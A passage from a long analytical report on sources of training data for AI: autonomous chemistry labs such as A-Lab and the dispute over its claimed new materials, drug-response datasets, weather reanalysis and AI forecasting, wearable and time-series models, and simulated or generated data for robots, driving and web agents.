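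5. If the target makes up less than half of the powder, another program uses the result to choose new ingredients, and the robots try again.

A-Lab tested 353 recipes over 17 days. By the corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 targets, although only 30% of the recipes worked. Most of the successes came from recipes based on published work. The update step improved the yield for nine targets, including six that initially had not formed at all.

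A-Lab also used the results of failed experiments to choose later ones. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of compounds, which sometimes let it predict that a new recipe would stall at the same intermediate product as an old one. Skipping such recipes reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80%.

The loop depends on a correct measurement in the fourth step. This step is easier for some laboratories because they only need to improve a number. Rainbow, a system covered in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals and adjusted its recipes to improve the efficiency and colour purity of their light. A-Lab had to identify what it had made, which is much easier to get wrong.

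### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

A-Lab's developers originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none were new. They checked 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes and found at least one of these errors in 35 of them:

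| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Very poor fit between the proposed structure and the measurement | 18 |
| A different structure substituted for the predicted one | 8 |
| A compound already in the main database of known structures | 3 |

The most common error involved crystals in which two elements occupy the same set of positions at random. Many real crystals are disordered in this way, but A-Lab's predictions gave each element its own fixed positions because the calculations can't represent a position that two elements share. The disordered version can be a known material even when nobody has made the ordered one.

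An ordered crystal often produces extra peaks in its diffraction pattern, but these can be very faint if the elements scatter X-rays almost identically. Tin and antimony do, because they have almost the same number of electrons. A-Lab reported an ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, but Leeman and colleagues could explain its pattern with two known compounds, one of them a disordered relative of the pigment Naples yellow.

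In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then checked the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work.

The two groups disagree partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues ask for proof that the material differs from known ones. Leeman and colleagues have the better case on novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that 22 of 35 claimed successes have known disordered versions, and its software found the same versions as Leeman and colleagues for 16 of them. A-Lab is still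 good evidence that robots can run such a campaign, but not that they discovered dozens of materials.

Human chemists have trouble with the same predictions. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases by melting the ingredients together. Only three were new compounds with an ordered structure that a database had predicted. Ten formed disordered versions. Three others were already known. The team had tried to exclude known compounds, but the databases' labels were incomplete. Predictions can be much more reliable within a well-understood family of compounds. In an earlier study that the team cites, 15 of 16 compounds formed as predicted.

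Software for reading diffraction patterns has improved since 2023. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), a newer program identified the main compounds in every pattern, but a manual check still revealed errors. Before using machine-read results, a buyer should ask for the raw patterns and the definition of success, and have an expert test a sample against known compounds. If two candidates fit a pattern equally well, the laboratory needs a different kind of measurement to tell them apart.

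### What failed experiments add

Published chemistry mostly describes reactions that worked. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) used A-Lab to collect failures as well. The team heated 1,035 pairs of common ingredients once each, at two-thirds of the lower melting point in the pair, which is an old rule of thumb. Of the 1,000 pairs they could analyse, only 25% formed a product containing both ingredients.

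Each result gives a limit on the unknown temperature at which the reaction starts:

- **If the pair reacted at temperature *T*, then *T*_start ≤ *T*.**
- **If it didn't react, then *T*_start > *T*.**

A model trained only on successes could satisfy every example by predicting an extremely low starting temperature. The failures rule this out.

Walters and colleagues trained a model on these limits and tested it on 26 reactions whose starting temperatures other experiments had measured directly. The model's average error was 88°C, compared with 131°C for the rule of thumb. Because the test was small, the true improvement could plausibly be from 2°C to 81°C.

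A model trained only on the new experiments had an average error of 180°C, worse than the rule of thumb. The better model was also trained on 866 published experiments, which covered a wider range of chemistry. A laboratory with a thousand consistent results may therefore still need less consistent published data.

That record often lacks details such as particle size and heating rate. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) also notes that published recipes omit critical factors. Walters and colleagues stored the ingredient masses, the measured temperatures, the raw diffraction pattern and its interpretation together so others can reinterpret the measurements.

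### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists are building similar datasets for drugs. Tahoe-100M contains measurements of gene activity in about 100 million individual cells exposed to different drugs. Developers hope that models trained on it will predict how cells respond to treatments that weren't in the training data, so that laboratories can test only the most promising treatments. One such model, Tahoe-x1, has three billion weights, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells* (2025).

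So far, large models have only a small advantage over simple ones on some tests. *Learning Perturbation-Specific Representations through Conditional Energy Prior for Cellular Response Prediction* (2026) compared several models on treatments from Tahoe-100M that were left out of training. It measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity in the 50 genes that changed most, where 1 is a perfect score. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.920. STATE, a large neural network, scored 0.952, and another neural network, Squidiff, scored 0.912. A linear model using features from an existing cell model scored 0.941, ahead of two of the four neural networks.

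STATE's lead is too large to be noise, but a linear model's high score suggests that the test is too easy to show what the larger models can do. The choice of measure may also explain why studies disagree. *VCBench* (2026) cites two papers that found simple methods as good as or better than deep learning at predicting the effects of genetic changes, and one that found deep learning can outperform them on better-calibrated measures.

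A buyer should ask how much more accurate a model is than the simplest guess, which is that a new drug will have the average effect of the drugs in the training data. The score should measure how well the model predicts the change in gene activity from untreated cells, because a model can predict total activity fairly well just from which genes are usually active. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a shared test that researchers proposed in 2025, could eventually do for this field what CASP did for protein structure prediction.

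### Results and plans in 2026

OpenAI has the most detailed laboratory results of the frontier developers whose partnerships are described here. It worked with the startup Molecule.one, using GPT-5.4 and an automated laboratory to improve a reaction that drug chemists use. The system ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis, while people wrote the prompts, corrected procedures and approved the experiments.

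OpenAI also worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months to find cheaper ways of making a protein. The partners reported cutting costs by 40% compared with human work, but their paper had not been peer-reviewed when WKNO covered it in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026). Each project improved one well-defined process, but neither shows that the data made GPT-5.4 or its successors better at chemistry in general.

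Lila Sciences has attracted more money than its published evidence explains. In December 2026, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $100 million on Lila's automated laboratories, to look for better data-centre cooling, fuels and packaging coatings, among other things. Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials* reports that a trial impressed Amazon's staff, but gives no measurements from it. Amazon will own any discoveries, and Lila has promised not to share what it learns with other customers. A customer should also settle who may train models on failed experiments, since these produce most of the data.

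Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by prominent AI researchers, is building similar laboratories, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Its co-founder Liam Fedus argues that AI should move into the laboratory after its success in mathematics (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026). He is arguing for the company's strategy, not reporting a result. Radical AI, whose chief science officer Gerbrand Ceder helped lead the A-Lab work, claims that it can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day.

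Warp Sciences, which raised $215 million in October 2026, plans to have chemists wear cameras and sensor gloves so that robots can learn from their movements. The company had published no performance data at launch, according to Inc. Russia.

The Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department programme for using AI in science, grew to nearly 300 research projects in its first year, according to *Science* on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, which credits Bloomberg. Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026) describes one project that will use X-ray data to study catalysts for making fuels. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, but the number of projects is little evidence of progress towards that goal.

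*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". Each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

### How long a dataset takes to collect

A developer who wants results for 10,000 conditions and runs each experiment three times to measure its reliability needs 30,000 experiments. A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, while Ginkgo ran 30,000 experiments in six months, or about 165 a day.

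The costs in the table are invented: $1 million a year for the laboratory and its staff, plus $50 of materials per experiment.

| | A-Lab's pace | Ginkgo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per day | 21 | 165 |
| Time for 30,000 experiments | About four years | Six months |
| Total cost | $5.5 million | $2 million |
| Cost per experiment | About $180 | About $67 |

A faster laboratory spends less on each experiment because it spreads its fixed costs over more of them. But the developer can't choose a laboratory on speed alone, because a machine that moves small amounts of liquid can't bake ceramic powders. The developer can save more time by choosing experiments well. If earlier results made half of the conditions unnecessary to test, A-Lab would need two years instead of four.

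### How laboratory data fails

Readings can differ from day to day because of a new bottle of chemicals, a warmer room or a different technician. These differences are called batch effects. If a laboratory tests one drug on Monday and another on Tuesday, a model can tell the drugs apart by learning to recognize the day. It will then score well on randomly chosen test samples but badly on samples from a new day. A buyer can check for batch effects by training a model to guess the day using only untreated samples. If the samples are split equally across ten days and there are no batch effects, the model should be right about 10% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, the readings differ by day, and the laboratory needs to include every treatment and control in several batches.

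**Missing negative results.** Only about a quarter of the pairs in the Walters experiment reacted, and 30% of A-Lab's recipes worked. If a seller's archive of exploratory experiments has a success rate of 95%, someone has probably left out failures. The buyer should ask for the robots' or technicians' full work logs and compare the number of experiments started with the number in the dataset.

Another laboratory may be unable to repeat a result because the effect depends on something nobody recorded, such as an impurity in one supplier's powder. In the Molecule.one project, chemists repeated 14 representative reactions by hand at a larger scale, and the new method gave higher yields in 11 of them. This check is useful, but people from the same project did it. Before buying a large dataset, a developer can pay an unconnected laboratory to repeat 20 randomly chosen experiments using only the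 written record. If its chemists have to ask the seller what to do, the record is incomplete.

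## Data from sensor networks

Sensor networks such as weather stations record conditions that nobody chose, unlike experiments in a laboratory. Because their data rarely include actions, developers mostly use them for prediction. The strongest results have been in weather forecasting.

### Reanalysis and the ERA5 archive

Weather observations are unevenly spread. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained Google's newest weather model partly on about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 regional ones, but most of the regional stations are in Europe and North America. Reanalysis fills such gaps by combining past observations with a physical model of the atmosphere:

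1. The physical model makes a short forecast from the last estimated state of the atmosphere.
2. Software compares the forecast with observations from stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites.
3. The software corrects the forecast, giving more weight to the more reliable source. The laws of physics carry each correction to nearby places and related quantities, so a pressure reading also changes the estimated wind.
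4. The corrected state becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

For one temperature at one place, the third step comes down to:

**estimate = forecast + *K* × (observation − forecast), with *K* = *f*² / (*f*² + *o*²)**

Here *f* and *o* are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of 1°C, then *K* is 0.8 and the estimate is 11.6°C.

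The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5, the standard reanalysis. Rasp and colleagues used its records from 1959 to 2015 on a grid of about a million points. With one snapshot every six hours, this period has only about 83,000 snapshots, but each contains about 90 million values.

ECMWF gives the archive away, even to companies, and its 2024 paper *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* calls this a major factor in the rapid rise of AI forecasting. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) traces that rise to 2022, when Ryan Keisler showed that a model could learn to forecast from ECMWF's reanalysis. According to *HealDA* (2026), three separately developed models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FengWu, later beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on most measures.

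These models typically learn to predict the weather six hours ahead, then use their own output to predict the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 such steps, so errors can compound. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an ECMWF model that uses 24-hour steps to limit this compounding and matches the physics model's skill in forecasts two to six weeks ahead.

### The newest forecasts

ECMWF has run its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics model since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS has an advantage of 12 to 24 hours over the physics model in the medium range. With a 24-hour advantage, its six-day forecast would be about as good as the physics model's five-day forecast.

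AI's advantage is less certain for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was substantially better than the AI-based AIFS ensemble at every range tested. Statistical correction removed much of the difference. The AI model was ten times faster and used about a thousandth of the energy.

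Forecasters often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score:

**score = average |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average |*X* − *X*′|**

*X* and *X*′ are forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble, and *y* is the observed value. A lower score is better. If the ensemble's two forecasts are 10°C and 14°C and the temperature turns out to be 12°C, the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If both forecasts had been 14°C, the score would be 2.

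Rasp and colleagues compared live forecasts from July and August 2026 and found that WeatherNext 3 had about 10% less error than the AIFS ensemble for conditions above the surface in the first week of the forecast. The test covered only six weeks, and WeatherNext's own developers ran it. In a separate test on all of 2024, WeatherNext 3 matched its predecessor's accuracy about six hours further ahead. The predecessor had come out a little over a year earlier, whereas forecasting traditionally took two and a half years to improve that much.

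WeatherNext 3's improvement in rain forecasts depended heavily on the data used to check them. The model reduced short-range error by up to 60% when measured against a NASA satellite product, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The radar and gauge figures are more reliable, because the team had also trained the model on the NASA product.

### Forecasting from raw observations

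A model trained only on reanalysis inherits the reanalysis's errors, which are largest for quantities such as rain and surface temperature. Its forecasts also can't begin until a new analysis is ready, so their starting point is 6 to 12 hours old. ECMWF slides cite an estimate that better starting conditions could extend useful forecasts by four or five days, compared with one or two from a better model.

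ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP does not use reanalysis. It takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will record next. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) tested it on June 2022. For air temperature near the ground, its error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the physics model at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day four. Its surface wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days. Higher in the atmosphere outside the tropics, it remained competitive with the physics model for only 24 to 36 hours. Its errors were larger in winter, which the team attributes partly to missing data such as snow observations.

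WeatherNext 3 adds hourly satellite images and station readings to reanalysis. At stations left out of training, its short-range temperature errors were up to 30% lower than its predecessor's and 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. At first, training on station readings caused strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and Himalayas. The team greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 random locations per hour, with values taken from the gridded data. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also combines observations with reanalysis to correct its errors. For now, raw observations are more useful as a supplement to reanalysis than as a replacement.

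### Satellite images

Satellites photograph the whole planet repeatedly, but someone usually has to visit a field to confirm what grows there, so labels are scarce. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) addresses this shortage with a model that summarises each place in a given year as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To map orchards, a user can train a small model on the embeddings of a few hundred known fields and apply it everywhere else.

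AlphaEarth's developers tested it on a range of mapping tasks and found that it was the only method that consistently outperformed the alternatives without retraining. They have released yearly embeddings for 2017 to 2024, which means many users don't need the original images or the computing power to process them. Yearly embeddings are better suited to mapping forests and crops than short events such as a week-long flood.

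### Wearable devices

Google has trained a series of models on smartwatch and fitness-band readings such as heart rate and movement. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) introduced the first. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) linked readings to text, and *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, SensorFM. The last row of the table is a dataset from *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) that outside researchers can download.

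| Dataset | People | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First Large Sensor Model | 165,000 | 40 million |
| SensorLM | 103,000 | 59.7 million |
| SensorFM | 5 million | 2 billion |
| OpenMHC | 11,894 | 67 million |

SensorFM's two billion hours of data average about 17 days per person. Its developers also advertise "more than one trillion minutes", but two billion hours is 120 billion minutes. The larger number makes sense only if they counted several signals from the same minute separately.

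People take smartwatches off to shower or charge them, so the records are full of gaps. If software fills the gaps with guesses, a model trained on the records learns the guesses. *LSM-2* (2025) hides some real readings during training and treats the existing gaps as hidden too. The model learns to reconstruct the deliberately hidden readings, whose true values are known, and can then work with incomplete data.

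Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM on 35 health tasks, such as predicting insulin resistance or depression. It did better than models built on hand-designed features on 34 of them. They also compared it on 30 tasks with a model that used only basic facts about the person, such as age, and SensorFM did better on 24.

Performance rose steadily when the team enlarged the data and the model together. The most specific figure is a 31% lower reconstruction error for a large model than for a small one trained on data from the same five million people, so it shows the benefit of a larger model, not of more data.

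Schuetz and colleagues rebuilt LSM-2 and trained it on their own dataset. The rebuilt model reduced error by 16.5% compared with a simple linear model across 32 prediction tasks, while XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees, reduced it by 12.3%. Neither beat the linear model at predicting medical conditions, although only the linear model received age, sex and body mass index. The rebuilt model was trained on about 3% as many hours of data as SensorFM, so the result doesn't refute Google's.

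The level of detail in the readings also matters to a buyer. LSM-2's advantage fell from 16.6% to 4.5% when the team used hourly instead of minute-by-minute data, and from fewer people. Most of the drop came from the coarser readings.

### Power grids, machines and other time series

Developers train a time-series foundation model on many series of numbers from different fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) describes different ways of turning the numbers into tokens. The first version of Amazon's Chronos rescales each reading and sorts it into one of a fixed set of ranges, which work like words. Google's TimesFM makes one token from a patch of consecutive readings. Salesforce's Moirai uses several patch sizes to suit different sampling rates.

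A day of readings taken every minute becomes 1,440 tokens if each reading is a token, but 45 if each token is a patch of 32 consecutive readings. Patches save computation but may make a brief spike harder to detect.

When different sensors feed one model, the developer also has to reconcile their timing. Averaging everything to the slowest rate is simple but discards detail. WeatherNext 3 uses separate input networks to convert its coarse and fine grids into a shared internal map.

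Tests against older methods show no clear winner. For *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 artificial series, which TimesFM-3 couldn't have seen in training. They divided each method's error by the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value or the value from one season earlier.

When forecasting 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario. Every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error in at least one scenario, and these methods did worst when the history covered only two seasonal cycles. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA, which predicts each value from earlier values and errors, was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal data that fitted its assumptions. On 101 economic series recorded after the models' training data ended, the two approaches were equally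 accurate.

TimesFM-3 is therefore a sensible first choice for making a short forecast from a short history. A buyer with a long history of data should try ARIMA first, especially since the licence for TimesFM-3's weights prohibits commercial use.

A small model trained on the owner's data can also be enough. When Schuetz and colleagues tested forecasts of wearable readings a day ahead, Chronos-2 reduced error by 36.4% compared with a seasonal naive forecast, and DLinear, a simple model trained on the dataset, reduced it by 35.9%.

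The choice of naive forecast can make a model's improvement look larger than it is, a problem that *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models* (2026) examines for electricity demand. Suppose a model's average error is 5%. If repeating yesterday's demand gives an error of 8%, the model appears to cut error by 38%. If repeating demand from the same day last week gives an error of 6%, the cut is only 17%. The second comparison is more useful to a buyer because its baseline is more accurate.

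None of these tests used vibration or torque readings from factory machines, so a manufacturer needs to run its own tests. It should also check who has the right to use the readings, which a later section covers.

### Do sensor streams improve general models?

Some evidence suggests that training on text helps a model learn from sensor data. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model to forecast time series, one already trained on text and the other starting with random weights. The copy with random weights needed up to 6.8 times as many training steps to match the other. They suggest that text teaches a model to follow repetition and trends, but they also cite several studies that found little benefit from language training.

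No published experiment appears to show that adding sensor readings to a general-purpose model's training improves its reasoning, coding or other unrelated work. The claim that weather or smartwatch data would make a frontier system more capable in general is therefore speculation.

Sensor data can still help a general model through a separate tool. Narayanswamy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write health summaries for 31 real people, with and without SensorFM's predictions. Four clinicians preferred the summaries with predictions, and rated them about as highly as summaries based on actual measurements. Gemini itself did not learn from the sensor data. In *OpenMHC*, Gemini models that made health predictions themselves generally did worse than the simpler methods.

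Training a general model directly on sensor readings would probably require text that explains them, and few readings come with such text. Zhang and colleagues used software to write captions at three levels: statistics such as the average heart rate, patterns such as a steady rise, and events such as a run or a night's sleep. These captions helped their model recognise activities it hadn't trained on. But a caption generated from the readings can't explain why someone's heart rate rose unless another record contains the reason.

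The amount of data is also small by the standards of language models. TimesFM-3's training set has more than a trillion readings, or about 31 billion patches, which is roughly a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's central estimate for public text. That total includes Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series.

A developer could test whether sensor data has general value by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, replacing 5% of one copy's text with sensor data and captions. The data would have general value if that copy did better on tasks unrelated to sensors. A third copy, trained with artificial data in place of the sensor readings, would show whether real readings were necessary.

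### How sensor data fails

Sensors drift. A thermometer whose error grows by 0.05°C a month will read 3°C too high after five years, and a model may learn this as a warming trend. Drift appears as a steadily growing difference from neighbouring sensors. A sudden jump more often means that someone moved or replaced the sensor, or changed its software. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues added trial data from the new version to their training set so that WeatherNext 3 could adjust to it.

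Sensor readings taken minutes apart are almost identical, so a random split can leak test data into training by putting near-copies in both the training and test sets. A weather developer should hold back whole years for testing, as *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) does by training on 1979 to 2014 and testing on 2015 to 2024. For wearables, each person's data should be in only one of the two sets.

Leaks are harder to avoid with foundation models, because their developers have used most public data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding that about 94% of 401 test datasets had appeared in the training data of at least one of 22 such models. A sharp fall in accuracy on readings recorded after a model's release suggests a leak. A test can also give a model information it wouldn't have in use, such as tomorrow's measured temperature when the model is forecasting electricity demand.

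The events that matter most may be too rare to train a model on, or even to test it on. Rasp and colleagues didn't score rainfall above 4 millimetres in six hours because there were too few cases for a reliable result. Machine failures pose the same problem. If each pump fails once in ten years, 500 pumps monitored for two years will produce about 100 failures. If there are ten kinds of failure, that is an average of ten examples of each, before setting any aside for testing.

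A model that always predicts "no failure" would be right on 99.97% of those 365,000 pump-days. A buyer should therefore judge a model by the share of failures it caught and the number of false alarms it raised, not by its overall accuracy. A false-alarm rate of 1% a day would produce about 3,650 false alarms, or more than 36 for every real failure.

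## When simulation can replace real records

Simulation can supply examples that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to record. Developers use three main substitutes for real records. A physics simulator uses objects' mass, friction and contacts to calculate how they move. A video-generating world model, trained to predict upcoming frames, produces footage of events that never happened. A simulated software environment imitates an app or website so that an agent can practise in it and receive a score. For tasks that involve moving solid objects, simulated demonstrations can now be nearly as useful as real ones, but only if the simulator looks and behaves enough like the real scene.

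### Physics simulators

*GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's humanoid-robot model, describes a common way to make simulated demonstrations:

1. People record a few dozen demonstrations by teleoperation.
2. Software cuts each one into segments that involve a single object.
3. The software places the objects elsewhere and shifts each segment to match. If a cup moves 10 centimetres to the left, so does the path of the hand that picks it up.
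4. The simulated robot replays the segments in order, and the software keeps the run only if the task succeeds.

NVIDIA says in a blog post that this method produced more than 750,000 movement sequences in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. The paper gives the number as 780,000, so the sequences average about 30 seconds each. The 6,500 hours is the total length of the movements and doesn't measure how much a robot can learn from them. For pre-training, NVIDIA made 10,000 sequences for each of 54 pairs of containers, so many of them differ only in where the objects are.

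NVIDIA also claims that adding the synthetic data to real data improved performance by 40%. It doesn't name the test or say whether the gain is relative. If the success rate started at 50%, a relative gain of 40% would raise it to 70%, while a gain of 40 percentage points would raise it to 90%. The main text of the paper doesn't report this comparison, so a buyer can't tell from the figure what to expect.

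Simulation can also be much slower than NVIDIA's figures suggest. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated rooms from smartphone images and turned 45 demonstrations into 4,800 of a humanoid walking and handling objects. The software had to correct or discard runs in which the robot missed its target or fell, and the process was only 1.8 times as fast as collecting real data. But a model trained only in simulation completed 66.7% of its tasks on a real robot, compared with 46.7% for one trained on real data.

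### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings during training so that reality becomes one more variation:

**goal = lowest average cost over all settings in a chosen range**

The simulation settings can include friction, mass, lighting and the delay between a command and the movement. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6 and training covers values from 0.4 to 1.0, the model has trained on similar floors even though nobody measured this one.

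The developer has to vary in simulation whatever will differ in real use. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) tested a walking robot on an incline after training it in three ways. Without randomisation, the robot fell in nine of ten trials. With varied friction, it fell in some trials and succeeded in others. Training on varied slopes taught it to cross uneven ground.

### Why walking transferred first

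Simulation works well for walking because a robot's body consists of rigid parts and its feet usually touch a firm surface. Success is also simple to score, since the robot should keep to the requested speed without falling. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained humanoids in simulation while varying their mass, friction and response delay and pushing them at random.

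Even walking can be hard to transfer from simulation when the ground is soft. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), humanoid controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation worked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor without any real-world training, but all of them fell on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Controllers trained with disturbances to their joint torques all crossed the mat.

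Cloth is harder still, because it bends, hides parts of itself and slips. A gripper holds it only while:

**sideways pull ≤ friction coefficient × grip force**

Many simulators let cloth creep out of the gripper even below this limit. Raising the friction coefficient keeps it in place, but then the cloth can stick to the fingers after they open.

*FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing simulator set-ups by replaying a T-shirt grasp that works reliably on a real robot. In 45 runs on each set-up, no run completed all three stages of grasping, holding and releasing the shirt. In one set-up the gripper rarely grasped the shirt at all, and in the other two it never let go. The team's own simulator reproduced all three stages every time.

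The task remains hard even with a better simulator. Hu and colleagues trained π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, on 200 simulated demonstrations per task. In simulation, it folded a T-shirt in only 36% of attempts. It flattened a lightly folded shirt 82% of the time, but a heavily crumpled one only 12%. Six fabric tasks ranked in nearly the same order of difficulty on a real robot as in simulation, so the simulator is useful for comparing tasks before anyone collects real data.

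### Generated video

A video model can make new robot recordings without equations for cloth or liquids. For GR00T N1, NVIDIA trained existing video models on 88 hours of teleoperation, then gave them real opening frames and new instructions. A language model removed videos that didn't follow the instructions, and an inverse dynamics model inferred the actions. This produced 827 hours of video and took about 105,000 processor hours, or 127 processor hours per hour of video. At an assumed $1 per processor hour, an hour of video would cost $127.

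Adding generated video brought a small benefit. NVIDIA gave the model a tenth of the usual real demonstrations for eight tasks, then added the video, and average success on the real robot rose by 5.8 percentage points. That is roughly five more successes in about 80 attempts, which could be luck. *GR00T N1* acknowledges that video-generation models still have trouble producing varied scenes that obey the laws of physics.

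A physics simulator can supply the movement while a video model supplies the appearance. *DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI coding agent to rebuild a scene from a photograph and write a program that does the task. The simulator runs the program with the objects in different places and records the actions. A video model then makes the simulated images realistic, while the recorded actions stay the same.

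Wang and colleagues compared real, simulated and mixed data on three tasks with a real two-armed robot: putting a can on a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder. They used π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, an imitation method without π0.5's broad pre-training. Each percentage in the table comes from 90 attempts.

| Demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated, original images | 12.2% | 27.8% |
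| 50 simulated, realistic images | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 48.9% | 62.2% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, original images | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated, realistic images | 72.2% | 82.2% |

The two simulated sets of 50 contain the same movements, so the difference between them comes entirely from the images. Adding 100 simulated demonstrations with the original images to the real ones barely changed success, while adding 100 with realistic images raised it by at least 20 points. The team didn't test 150 real demonstrations, which might have done better than the mixture.

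Realistic images also worked better than ordinary domain randomisation. When Wang and colleagues changed the object, the background colour or the lighting, π0.5 succeeded in 61 of 90 attempts after training on varied realistic images, compared with 17 after training on randomised simulator images.

Other mixtures have had less consistent results. *Point Bridge* (2026) got uneven results from mixing real and simulated images, probably because its simulated scenes didn't closely resemble the real ones. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), raising the ratio of simulated to real data from 1:1 to 5:1 increased Diffusion Policy's success rate from 60% to 80% on one task. Another model, ACT, never succeeded at two of the four tasks, whatever the ratio.

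The order of training can matter too. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reports 92.5% success on a nut-assembly task after training on simulated and real data together, compared with 77% after training on simulated data and then real data.

### Generated driving scenes

Waymo (2026) describes a world model that can show what might have happened if the driver had chosen differently, which a vehicle log can't. For example, engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first. They can also move other road users, or type a request for snow or a different time of day.

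Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. After further training, the model can produce lidar readings as well as camera images. It can therefore generate events that Waymo's cars may never have recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses these scenes to train its driving system on rare events.

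Waymo hasn't published a measured improvement in driving or a cost per scene. It says long scenes are harder to keep stable and need more computation, although a more efficient version of the model needs less. A scene can look right while other drivers in it behave unrealistically. A developer can test for this by giving the model the beginnings of many real recordings and comparing its continuations with what happened. This test works for ordinary traffic, but there may be no recording of a tornado to compare against.

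### Artificial software for agents

Training on real software is expensive because every attempt occupies a live page or a virtual computer, according to *MintAct* (2026). *MintAct* instead used practice software built by coding agents, with about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated environments. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent writes a working copy of a real website from screenshots, then tests and repairs it. An AI agent can then place many wrong orders on the copy without charging anyone, and the developer can reset the site after each attempt.

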